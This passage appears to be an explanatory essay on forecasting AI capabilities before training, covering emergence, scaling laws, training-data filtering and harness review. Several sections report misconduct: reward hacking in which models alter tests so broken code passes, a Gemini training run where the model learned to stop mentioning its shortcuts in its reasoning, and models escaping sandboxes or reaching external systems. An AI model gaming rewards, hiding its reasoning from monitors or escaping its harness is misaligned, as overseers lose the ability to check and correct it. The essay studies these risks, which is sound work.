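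Berti and colleagues also describe an analysis by Sun and Wang that seems to conflict with evidence of abrupt gains in ability. It covered two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 public models and found that performance rose gradually and unevenly on all twelve benchmarks. The results are compatible, because an average over many models can rise gradually even if each model acquires an ability abruptly.

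The choice of score explains some reported jumps in ability but not all, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into models' internal workings. As of late 2026, researchers still could not say in general which jumps reflect a change in the model's mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists as an open problem whether small models can be used to forecast the threshold at which an ability appears.

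### Naming the dangerous point in advance

Schaeffer and colleagues plotted their smooth curves using models that already existed. A reviewer of a planned model would need to know before training how likely the model is to get each token right on the task, how many tokens have to be right, and what success rate would be dangerous.

A small error in forecasting per-token accuracy, p, can produce a large error in forecasting whether a model will succeed at a task. Suppose a forecast puts p between 0.95 and 0.98. For a 20-token answer, this means an average of between 1 and 0.4 wrong tokens, but the chance of a perfect answer ranges from 36 to 67 per cent. If the task takes 100 tokens, that chance ranges from 0.6 to 13 per cent.

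Real harm often depends on completing the whole task. A program that attacks a server usually fails if one memory address in it is wrong, and an attacker who can't repair it gains little from the parts that are right. For that attacker, all-or-nothing scoring is the more realistic test, and the jump it records reflects a real change in what they can do. A skilled attacker, however, may be able to correct the last few tokens themselves.

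At p = 0.80, the model in the table succeeds about once in 87 attempts. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts, and can tell which one worked, has a 69 per cent chance of at least one success, so the model is already dangerous in that attacker's hands when its score is barely above zero.

The argument about scoring is still useful to testers. A tester who counts tokens or measures probabilities can see progress while the pass rate is close to zero, and so has some warning. But this requires a model to measure and a task with known correct answers.

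### Three kinds of ignorance

Before training, a reviewer may not know whether a model will gain a particular ability. They may expect the ability but not know at what scale it will appear. Or the ability may not have occurred to anyone, so no test for it exists. Reviewers of ordinary software designs mostly avoid the first two problems but also face the third.

Weird machines aside, a software team decides whether a program will have a function by choosing whether to write it or import a library that contains it. A language model's developer can make an ability less likely, for example by leaving the relevant knowledge out of the training data, but often can't guarantee the ability or rule it out. Wei and colleagues listed dozens of tasks that no model could do at the time. They considered these tasks the prime candidates for abilities that would emerge later, but accepted that some abilities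 might never appear.

The effect of scale on a model's capabilities has only a weak counterpart in ordinary software. A bigger server doesn't add new functions to a password-reset feature. A website that works for a thousand users may fail with a million, but engineers can simulate the traffic beforehand, and the failure affects functions they already know about.

Developers can reduce uncertainty about the effects of scale on a language model by extrapolating from smaller models. However, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, got reliable forecasts of mathematics scores only from models within about a hundredfold of the target's compute. Signs inside a model can also help researchers predict an ability during training. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small transformers that differed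 only in their seed and predicted when each would learn to copy a repeated pattern. The sign was an attention head known to form before the ability, and it appeared about 15 per cent of the training run ahead. In an artificial language designed to mislead this method, the same sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs where copying could not develop. Howe fixed this by combining two signs, but the method works only for a named ability whose mechanism researchers already understand.

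People cannot forecast an ability until someone has named it. OpenAI found that GPT-3 could do arithmetic because someone wrote ten arithmetic tests, and the claims about BIG-Bench cover only the tasks its contributors thought of. Wei and colleagues thought that probably nobody knew the full range of tasks that language models could already perform. Software reviewers also miss flaws they haven't thought to look for. Chip designers had used branch prediction for decades before the Spectre paper appeared, and few people had thought to review it for leaks.

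## What can still be decided before training

Once someone has named a dangerous ability, a developer can act before training by removing text that the model would learn it from, choosing what training will reward, and restricting what the finished model can access.

### Removing knowledge from the training data

A model is unlikely to know facts that are missing from its training data, but a developer who wants to keep certain facts out has to find them among hundreds of millions of documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, and compared those trained on the hazardous documents with those trained without them.

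The filter has two steps. A program first searches each document for terms such as "pathogen", using a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. For each of the others, a classifier, which is a small model that sorts text into categories, estimates how likely the document is to contain hazardous knowledge, and the program discards any that score above a chosen threshold. Because the classifier processed only the documents that the word search flagged, it used less than 1 per cent as much compute as training.

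The strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the word search had caught. This removed more than 8 per cent of the pretraining documents, presumably including many harmless ones on medicine. A weaker filter used the classifier for the last phase of pretraining, when the developer feeds the model more high-quality and specialised text. It removed about 5 per cent of the documents in that phase, compared with 9 per cent for the strict filter.

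To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. The questions are harmless but cover related knowledge, such as how viruses mutate. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent of them right, while random guessing gets 25 per cent. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, they scored each answer separately by its perplexity, so that the model couldn't compare the options.

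On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with the best post-training safeguards. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

The filter's main advantage was that its effect was hard to undo. Anyone who can download a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller body of text. A few hundred steps or fewer are usually enough to remove a safeguard added in post-training. When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on hazardous biology text, the models resisted 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood. However, this attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, so an attacker with a larger budget might get further.

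One of those post-training safeguards was circuit breaking, a method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text. It has almost the opposite strengths:

| Attack | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on hazardous biology | Resists | Fails early |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text | Resists | Fails early |
| Putting a passage with the answer in the prompt | Fails | Resists |
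| Fine-tuning and such a passage together | Fails | Fails |

The filter's most serious limit is that a model with web search may recover much of what the developer removed. For the third attack, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions that a non-expert should find hard alone but trivial after reading the summary of a particular biology paper. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find the information too, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a task that requires finding and combining hundreds of papers.

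### Judging a filter before anyone trains on it

A filter is part of the training plan, so a reviewer can read its word list, sample what it discards and question its threshold. But the reviewer can't be sure from this how the filter will change the model, as Anthropic found when it filtered text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) compared six ways of recognising harmful documents. The most accurate on a set of artificial documents was to have a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, apply written rules. This was too expensive to run on all the training data, so the team tried it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. A model trained on the filtered data did slightly *better* on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered text. The team suspects that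 real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

O'Brien and colleagues expected that adding false information about hazardous biology would protect filtered models further, but it often raised their scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

With the smaller classifier alone, Anthropic's filter reduced accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing gets 25 per cent, so the share of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing that remained was

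(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67,

which means that the filter removed about a third of it. The team found no significant drop in general knowledge, science, code, mathematics or prose. But the unfiltered model was not far above guessing to begin with. The result is better evidence that a filter can be selective than that it would make a highly capable model safe.

In a later experiment, *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, researchers from Anthropic and Stanford tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, by filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents. Token filtering worked better than document filtering. With it, a developer training a model with 1.8 billion weights would need about 7,000 times as much compute to reach the same medical ability, while the models kept their abilities in related fields.

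The models in *Deep Ignorance* are small by current standards. Even GPT-3, from 2020, had about 25 times as many weights. Larger models may be better at working out missing facts from the ones they have, and these experiments can't rule that out.

### Skills that overlap with useful ones

Filtering suits knowledge that is concentrated in recognisable documents. Chen and colleagues caution that general scientific ability helps honest and malicious users alike, and leave open how precisely a filter can separate the two.

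Hacking is probably a harder case. A model needs to know how sign-in tokens work and follow a program's logic across several services to notice that a thief's 30-day token still works after a password reset. A good programming assistant needs the same knowledge and skill. Filtering out published attacks and descriptions of known flaws might well slow an attacker down, but Mythos Preview became a skilled hacker through general training in coding and reasoning. Removing the sources of that skill would also remove much of what customers pay for. None of the three filtering experiments tested this, so the size of that loss is unknown.

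A filter also covers only the subjects its designers thought of, so there will be no word list for an ability that nobody anticipated.

### Choosing what training rewards

The developer decides what reinforcement learning rewards and penalises, but can't be sure what a model will learn from those choices. A common problem is reward hacking, in which the model finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task. For example, a model asked to repair a program might change the tests so that the broken program passes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and such shortcuts often appear there, so developers can catch some of them by reading it.

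In October 2026, Google gave an example of how this can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while terms related to reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone who judged the run by those terms would have wrongly concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4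 per cent by the end.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from whatever applied the penalty. In that run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, although the run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released.

A review before training could have caught the mistaken connection. The code that runs reinforcement learning is ordinary software, so a team can draw a data-flow diagram of it, with the model's reasoning and its final answer as separate arrows. Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, so a reviewer would object to an arrow from the reasoning to the penalty. If the plan already followed the policy, the diagram would have looked correct and the mistake would have been in the code. An automatic check could guard against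 that by stopping the run if any reasoning text reaches the code that calculates the penalty.

The effect on the model was harder to predict. A reviewer might have guessed that penalising the reasoning would teach the model not to mention its shortcuts, but not that the share left unmentioned would more than triple or that signs of cheating would increase. Google could find this out only by training the model and checking both its solutions and its reasoning for shortcuts.

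A model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning can also go unnoticed until someone tests for it. Cheng points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew when it was released because the relevant test did not yet exist. A developer who plans to monitor a model by reading its reasoning is assuming that the model has little such control, and that assumption needs testing on each new model.

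### Reviewing the software around a model

Design review applies to the harness around a model as it does to any other software. In July 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, published an AI supplement to its general framework for secure software development. The supplement, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), goes through the framework task by task and adds whatever is specific to AI. It adds nothing to the design review task, in which automated checks and a qualified person who did not work on the design confirm that it meets the security requirements.

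They have more to add on threat modelling. Their list of threats includes poisoned training data, prompts that overload a system, misconfigured data pipelines and the theft of a model's weights. They recommend that developers:

- apply the principle of least privilege, under which each person or program gets only the access it needs;
- allow only indirect access to the weights, and consider preventing all human access to them;
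- store reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, separately from the model and its data;
- log, analyse and validate everything that goes into or comes out of the model.

Booth and colleagues also suggest checking that no model makes significant security decisions without a person involved.

Suppose the website from the password-reset example adds an AI assistant for customers who can't sign in. The team gives it two tools. One shows whether an account is locked, and the other sends a reset link to the email address on file. The assistant has no tool for changing that address and no connection to the internet, and the server logs every tool use. A thief may persuade the assistant that they own the account, but the link still goes to the real owner's inbox. Someone reviewing the harness can work this out from the diagram without knowing how capable the model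 is.

This holds only as long as the model can't break out of the harness. A weak model will stay inside a badly configured sandbox because it can't find the gap, but a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems might get out. One of OpenAI's unreleased models has already accessed external systems. Reviewers therefore have to treat the model as a possible attacker and decide how skilled an attacker to plan for. The diagram doesn't show how skilled the model will be, so before training they can only forecast it.

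The NIST supplement covers only cybersecurity, and it leaves out the deployment and operation of AI systems, when a customer may connect a model to new tools. Booth and colleagues note that the usual methods work for a model's source code, but that its final weights are defined only after training. They ask developers to document whatever their secure development practices don't cover.

### Safety of the model or of the system

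If reviewers can inspect the harness much more thoroughly than the model, perhaps developers should look for safety mainly in the harness. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader version of this argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, March 2024). They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it.

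Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be ordinary, such as a reminder about a deadline. The harm is in the linked web page, which is never shown to the model that wrote the email. To prevent a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to prevent it from writing any emails. They make the same point about biological weapons, because most of the questions an attacker would ask concern ordinary laboratory work.

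Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse have to be outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also review hundreds of requests from one account, which gives it far more evidence than a model has when it answers a single request. They still want experts to attack models in tests, but as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

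The argument is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking, and they accept that some output, such as sexual images of children, is harmful in any context. One of their supporting judgements is also out of date. They considered the extra risk from openly available models that find software flaws to be low, but two years later Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding them.

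Two months later, Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. Cullen agrees that many safety measures belong in the system or its surroundings, but argues that others belong in the model and that developers have to decide case by case.

There is a strong case for building some safeguards into the model itself, because anyone who steals the weights, or downloads them after an open release, can run the model without the developer's permissions, logs or account checks. They can also fine-tune it to remove its refusals. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the filtering experiment, points out that suppressing a model's knowledge after training can work only if every user goes through an interface that the developer monitors. Filtering dangerous material out of the data before training stays effective for longer, because the knowledge was never in the weights.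 It also avoids the problem in the phishing example, since a model that lacks a dangerous fact doesn't have to judge who is asking for it.

This objection only partly undermines Narayanan and Kapoor's position. A stolen model runs without the developer's harness, but an email scanner at the victim's company works just as well against it. Filtering also can't help much with phishing, because the skill involved is writing a good email.

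For biology, a developer can combine a filter with controls on access, and the filter will still offer some protection if the weights leak. For hacking, where no one has shown that a filter would work, more depends on keeping the weights secure and on other organisations patching their software before an attacker has a comparable model. Those organisations need time to patch, so it matters how early a developer can tell that such a model is coming.

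## Forecasting loss and test scores before training

Before a large training run, a developer can train a series of much smaller models, measure how they improve as compute grows, and extend the trend to the planned run. The developer usually predicts the new model's loss from its compute, then its test score from the loss.

### From compute to loss

For the first step, researchers fit a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to training compute:

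loss = E + A × C^(−α)

- C is the training compute in FLOP.
- E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. It is above zero because a text can often continue in several reasonable ways.
- A × C^(−α) is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. A sets its size.
- α sets how quickly the reducible loss shrinks. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies it by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89.

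The developer fits E, A and α to the compute and loss of the small models, then puts the planned compute into the formula to forecast the large model's loss. This assumes that the developer will train the large model in the same way as the small ones and on the same mix of data. Researchers usually give loss in nats, which use natural logarithms instead of base-2 ones. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

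### From loss to a score

A weak model scores at chance and a very strong one gets nearly everything right, so researchers often link loss to score with an S-shaped curve called a logistic. They fit it to models whose loss and score they have already measured.

Here is a toy forecast with invented numbers. A developer's largest model used 10²⁴ FLOP and has a loss of 1.0 nats. The floor is 0.5, so the reducible loss is also 0.5, and α is 0.05. The next run will use 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times as much. The reducible loss will be 0.5 × 100^(−0.05), or about 0.397, which makes the total about 0.897. For the test that worries the developer, the second step is

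score = 1 / (1 + exp((loss − 0.90) / 0.01)).

A model with a loss of 0.90 would get half the answers right, and the 0.01 makes the curve steep.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1.000 | 0.005% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.946 | 1% |
| 10²⁶ | 0.897 | 57% |
| 10²⁷ | 0.854 | 99% |

A hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only a tenth but raises the score from almost zero to more than 50 per cent. The score forecast is also sensitive to small errors in the predicted loss. An error of 0.005 (about half of one per cent) in either direction moves the predicted score to 45 or 69 per cent.

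Misestimating the floor can cause a larger error, because the developer has to infer it from models whose loss is still far above it. If the developer fits the law only to runs between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP, a law with a floor of 0.4 and an α of about 0.044 would agree with the true one to within 0.001 nats over that range, so the developer could hardly tell the two apart. At 10²⁶ FLOP the wrong law gives a loss of 0.887, and a score of 78 per cent instead of 57.

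The second step has a more basic problem. The toy case specifies where the curve turns (0.90) and how steep it is, but a developer whose best model gets one answer in 22,000 right has no way to know either.

### How accurate loss forecasts have been

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known successful loss forecast. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and predicted GPT-4's final loss on a dataset of the company's own code. It made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to the prediction. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, data or training compute, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation.

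*Meta Models* (2026) reports forecast errors for Delphi, a public series of language models that share one training recipe. The Delphi team's own forecast was off by an average of 0.0182 nats on seven large runs, the biggest of which used 333 times as much compute as any of the small runs. A standard scaling law fitted to the small runs was off by 0.149 nats, about eight times as much. A newer statistical method reduced the average error to 0.0093 nats, although its error on the biggest run was 0.032 nats.

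These errors are small for predicting the loss, but they may be too large for predicting a score if the second curve is steep. In the toy case, an error of 0.0182 would leave the predicted score anywhere between 18 and 89 per cent.

Leaving out the floor makes forecasts much less accurate. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) describes forecasts for the larger Pythia models based on the five smallest, which had up to 1.4 billion weights. Without a floor, the formula underestimated the loss of the 12-billion-weight model by 0.50 nats. Adding one cut the average error on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 22 to 6 per cent.

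The small models also need well-chosen training settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with as few as 4 million weights and varied their hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses for a run, such as how far each step changes the weights. They could see no scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations at each size, but they got an accurate one with 256. Small models are very sensitive to these settings, and a few tries seldom find good ones. The law predicted loss well for models about ten times larger. For even larger models, small sampling errors grew, and independent sets of runs gave very different floors, as in the toy case.

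An outside reviewer who wants to check a forecast therefore needs to know how the developer chose and tuned the small models. Published papers often don't give enough detail for this. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that most left out details needed to reproduce the results.

### When test scores follow a trend

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. It skipped the loss step and fitted a formula directly to compute:

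−(average of log pass rate) = a × C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. OpenAI fitted the positive constants a and k to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It registered the predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using only information available before training began.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It called the predictions very accurate for the group it showed in detail and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The method needs a measurable pass rate, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once, given enough attempts. That excludes the problems where a sudden gain would be most surprising. OpenAI also reported a reasoning test, Hindsight Neglect,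 on which models had been getting worse as they grew. Extending that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed it.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39 per cent) on which scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores worsened, rose and then fell, fluctuated erratically, showed no trend, or stayed flat before climbing suddenly.

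Seemingly minor details could also change the trend. On a conversational question-answering test, which of two training datasets looked better depended on whether researchers measured loss on web pages or on program code. On a common-sense test, one research group's models followed a clean trend, while another's improved and then declined. One difference between the two groups' setups was the number of answer choices.

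Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. The researchers, from Apple, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion weights and tested them on twelve popular benchmarks. Like OpenAI, they predicted scores directly from compute:

−log Q = A / C^α

Here Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero, and A and α differ by benchmark. On models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those used in the fit, the average error was about 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

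Krajewski and colleagues also found that the direct forecast was off by an average of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step forecast. A two-step forecast could closely match the models used to fit it and still be wrong about larger ones. They attribute this to the score step magnifying errors from the loss step.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as regular only if its scores fell on a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a task that stays at chance and then climbs counted as irregular. Apple's formula can fit an S-shaped curve, and the Apple researchers excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. They also kept the architecture, the data mix and the number of training tokens per weight fixed, whereas Lourie and colleagues studied models from different projects,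 trained on different text.

Apple's own experiments show how much the fixed data mix matters. When the researchers trained a second series on general web text alone, eight of the twelve benchmarks still followed the formula, but scores on code and mathematics were at chance. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) also reports that two series of models trained on the same sources in different proportions, with the same compute, scored differently on tests of reasoning and common sense. Public models with the same average loss could also score differently, so a correct loss forecast would not have been enough to predict their scores. Ge, Xing and colleagues, who wrote the paper, improved their predictions by giving more weight to the tokens that mattered for a particular skill.

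A score forecast is therefore most reliable when a developer plans to train a modestly larger version of an existing model on similar data, and the existing model already does better than chance on the test. It is much less reliable when the developer changes the data to improve coding or increases compute a hundredfold.

Developers can also look at what others have achieved with a given amount of pretraining compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* uses results from thousands of public models to estimate the score that only 2 per cent of models exceed after post-training. On four of six benchmarks, estimates from one period's models also held for the next period's. In mathematics, the top scores kept rising at the same compute, so an estimate from older models would have been too low.

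### Tasks that small models cannot do

Forecasting is hardest when every existing model scores at or near chance on a task, as in the toy example. Extrapolating from those scores predicts that the next model will also score near chance, but some abilities appear too abruptly for that prediction to be safe to rely on. Two groups have found ways to get a usable signal from models that still fail.

In the first study, *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned small models on examples of the task. Fine-tuning makes the ability appear in a weaker model, and it appeared earlier when the researchers used more examples. They fine-tuned checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights on different amounts of data. They then fitted a curve relating the amount of data to the loss at which scores begin to rise, and extended it back to the few examples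 an ordinary prompt might contain. This gave a forecast of the loss at which an untuned model would start to succeed.

Snell and colleagues checked the forecasts against existing models with 7 and 13 billion weights. All four were within 0.1 nats of the true value. The researchers then held back the stronger checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked:

| Test | How far ahead the forecast worked, in compute |
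|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

Snell and colleagues acknowledge that this is far short of the thousandfold range of OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, although OpenAI worked with problems that small models could already solve. An error of 0.1 nats can also be large in practice. For Meta's Llama 2 models, the researchers equated a gap of 0.15 nats with increasing model size from 70 billion to about 325 billion weights.

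That estimate comes from applying the method to a harder task, the programming benchmark APPS. The largest Llama 2 model solved 0.16 per cent of the problems at the first attempt. The forecast was that the ability would appear at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this because no Llama 2 model of that size existed. The method may also work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills in one task.

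In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (late 2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues made the test easier instead of training the model. They gave models part of a worked solution, either the opening or the whole text with some words hidden. In a third version, a stronger model influenced the choice of each token. By varying the amount of help, they turned one hard test into a series of easier ones on which small models could score. They fitted a single formula relating scores to both compute and help, then used it to predict what a large model would score with no help.

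Without hints, the Delphi models got almost nothing right on GSM8K until they reached about 10²² FLOP. When van Adrichem and colleagues showed them a solution with half the words hidden, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7 per cent. The researchers used models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP to forecast the unaided score of a model with a thousand times as much compute. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score of 25.9 per cent, while a standard scaling law fitted to the same models missed by 13 points. Across several families of models and three mathematics and expert-knowledge tests, using hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

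This is a large improvement on tasks that small models fail, but the researchers already had the large models when they designed the method. Their main comparison also left out cases where every model in a family scored zero on the original test, so it provides little evidence about false alarms, meaning predictions of an ability that never appears.

Both methods need material that may be hard to obtain for a dangerous task. Van Adrichem and colleagues used correct worked solutions, and Snell and colleagues often needed a few hundred training examples. To apply either method to a cyberattack that no model can yet carry out, a developer would first have to collect or write successful attacks.

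### Forecasts from the early part of a run

Some of the lowest published errors come from methods that need results from the run they are forecasting. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to predict how a language model's scores will develop. The network uses the model's scores so far and its probability for each of 256,000 tokens. The token probabilities are included because two models with the same average loss can have very different patterns of easy and hard tokens.

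On 66 tasks, the network's mean error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for logistic laws. The logistic laws had an advantage, because the researchers gave them the true later loss and they only had to convert it to a score. The network also produces a range for each forecast. Ranges meant to contain the true score 80 per cent of the time did so 77.6 per cent of the time, so the stated uncertainty was about right. But the network made each forecast after seeing the first 20 per cent of the run, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue a run but not whether to start one.

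Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also examine the individual token predictions behind the loss. They have a model read an expert's solution and measure, for example, how often the expert's next token is among the model's top few guesses. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still recognise many of the right steps. By tracking these measures across a run's early checkpoints, they forecast later scores over an 18-fold range of compute with about half the error of existing methods.

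Patel and colleagues found that these measures can help a developer choose training data before a large run starts. They ranked 25 possible datasets for a model with 1 billion weights by testing much smaller models, which took about a ten-thousandth of the compute that direct testing would need for the same accuracy. The ranking shows which data will probably produce the better model, but not how good that model will be.

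A more stable measure doesn't always give a better forecast. To predict mathematics scores, Schaeffer and colleagues tried a formula that used a model's probability for a correct worked solution. Its fitted values stayed stable even when they came from models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. Formulas based on compute were stable over a much narrower range, but their final predictions were about as accurate.

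### Dangerous capabilities

Nearly all of these results concern school mathematics, general knowledge, common sense and short programs. Researchers choose such tests because they are public and have results for many models. A developer deciding whether to start a training run needs forecasts for tasks such as breaking into a well-protected network, for which there are fewer tests and past results.

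The nearest published forecast covers cybersecurity. In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues) predicted how well AI agents would do by early 2026 on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and on benchmarks of software engineering and AI research. It used each model's release date to predict its rating in human comparisons, then used that rating to predict its benchmark score. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, it forecast scores of 54 per cent for general-purpose agents with little elicitation and 87 per cent for the best agents.

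The 33-point gap shows how much a forecast depends on assumptions about elicitation. The method also uses a date as its input rather than a training plan, so it can indicate roughly when the industry will reach a certain score, but not whether a particular company's next run will.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to get from benchmark scores to harm. Researchers can measure uplift, the extra success that people have at a harmful task when they use a model, but the experiments may take months and new models arrive faster than that. The paper suggests using past experiments to fit a formula:

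uplift ≈ β₁ × (score on test 1) + β₂ × (score on test 2) + …

Each β is the effect of one public test's score on uplift, and the tests would differ between biology and hacking. A developer could in principle put forecast scores into this formula before training. The formula is so far a proposal, and using it this way would add a third step to the forecast, with its own errors.

Other researchers forecast dangerous behaviour in models that already exist. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) covers harmful answers that are too rare to appear in a small test but may appear once a model handles far more requests. The researchers used the most worrying results from a limited set of prompts to estimate the risk at that larger scale. Their questions covered 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a forecast of reward hacking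 from measurements taken during training, which scored 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both methods could help a developer after training has begun.

OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 report that accurate forecasts of capabilities are important for safety. It planned to register predictions for various capabilities before starting large training runs and hoped that other developers would do the same. More than three years later, it is hard to find a published forecast of a dangerous capability that a developer made before training and then compared with the finished model.

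Howe's forecasts of copying in small transformers show what such a comparison would involve, although Howe made them during training, not before it. Howe fixed the method before seeing the test runs, gave a range for each prediction and counted false alarms. Howe calls warning signs that nobody has tested this way "weather lore, not weather forecasting". A frontier developer would find it harder to build such a record, because it trains few models at the largest scale and each one gives only one result per forecast.

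## Capability gains that pretraining forecasts miss

A developer could forecast a planned model's pretraining loss exactly and still be surprised by what the finished model can do. The loss describes the model at the end of pretraining, but reinforcement learning, longer reasoning before an answer, tools, and better prompts raise its ability later. In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about how much these later gains matter, and each published loss figures that AI companies normally keep secret.

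### How ability grows while loss stays the same

When a developer measures loss, the model gets one guess at each position in the text. It can't work through a problem first, run a program or look anything up. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), OpenAI notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, does not reduce perplexity.

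A pretrained model can get better at security review in several ways that leave its pretraining loss the same. Suppose it checks the password-reset design and only occasionally spots the problem with the 30-day token. Reinforcement learning could reward successful attempts, so that the model takes the same approach more often. Longer reasoning would let it follow the token through each service before answering. With a tool that runs the website, it could test each idea and keep the one that works. A better prompt might tell it to check old sign-ins.

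Reinforcement learning also teaches a model to make good use of much longer reasoning. Part of the gain therefore depends on how much computing power someone allots to each answer, which a training plan doesn't determine.

Researchers had tried to measure such gains before reasoning models existed. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques such as tool use, prompting methods and picking the best of several answers. They compared the techniques by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most gave gains equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Where a technique needed fine-tuning, this typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The estimates came from published results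 on particular benchmarks, so they don't show that every ability improves this much.

### OpenAI's figures and the proposal for common limits

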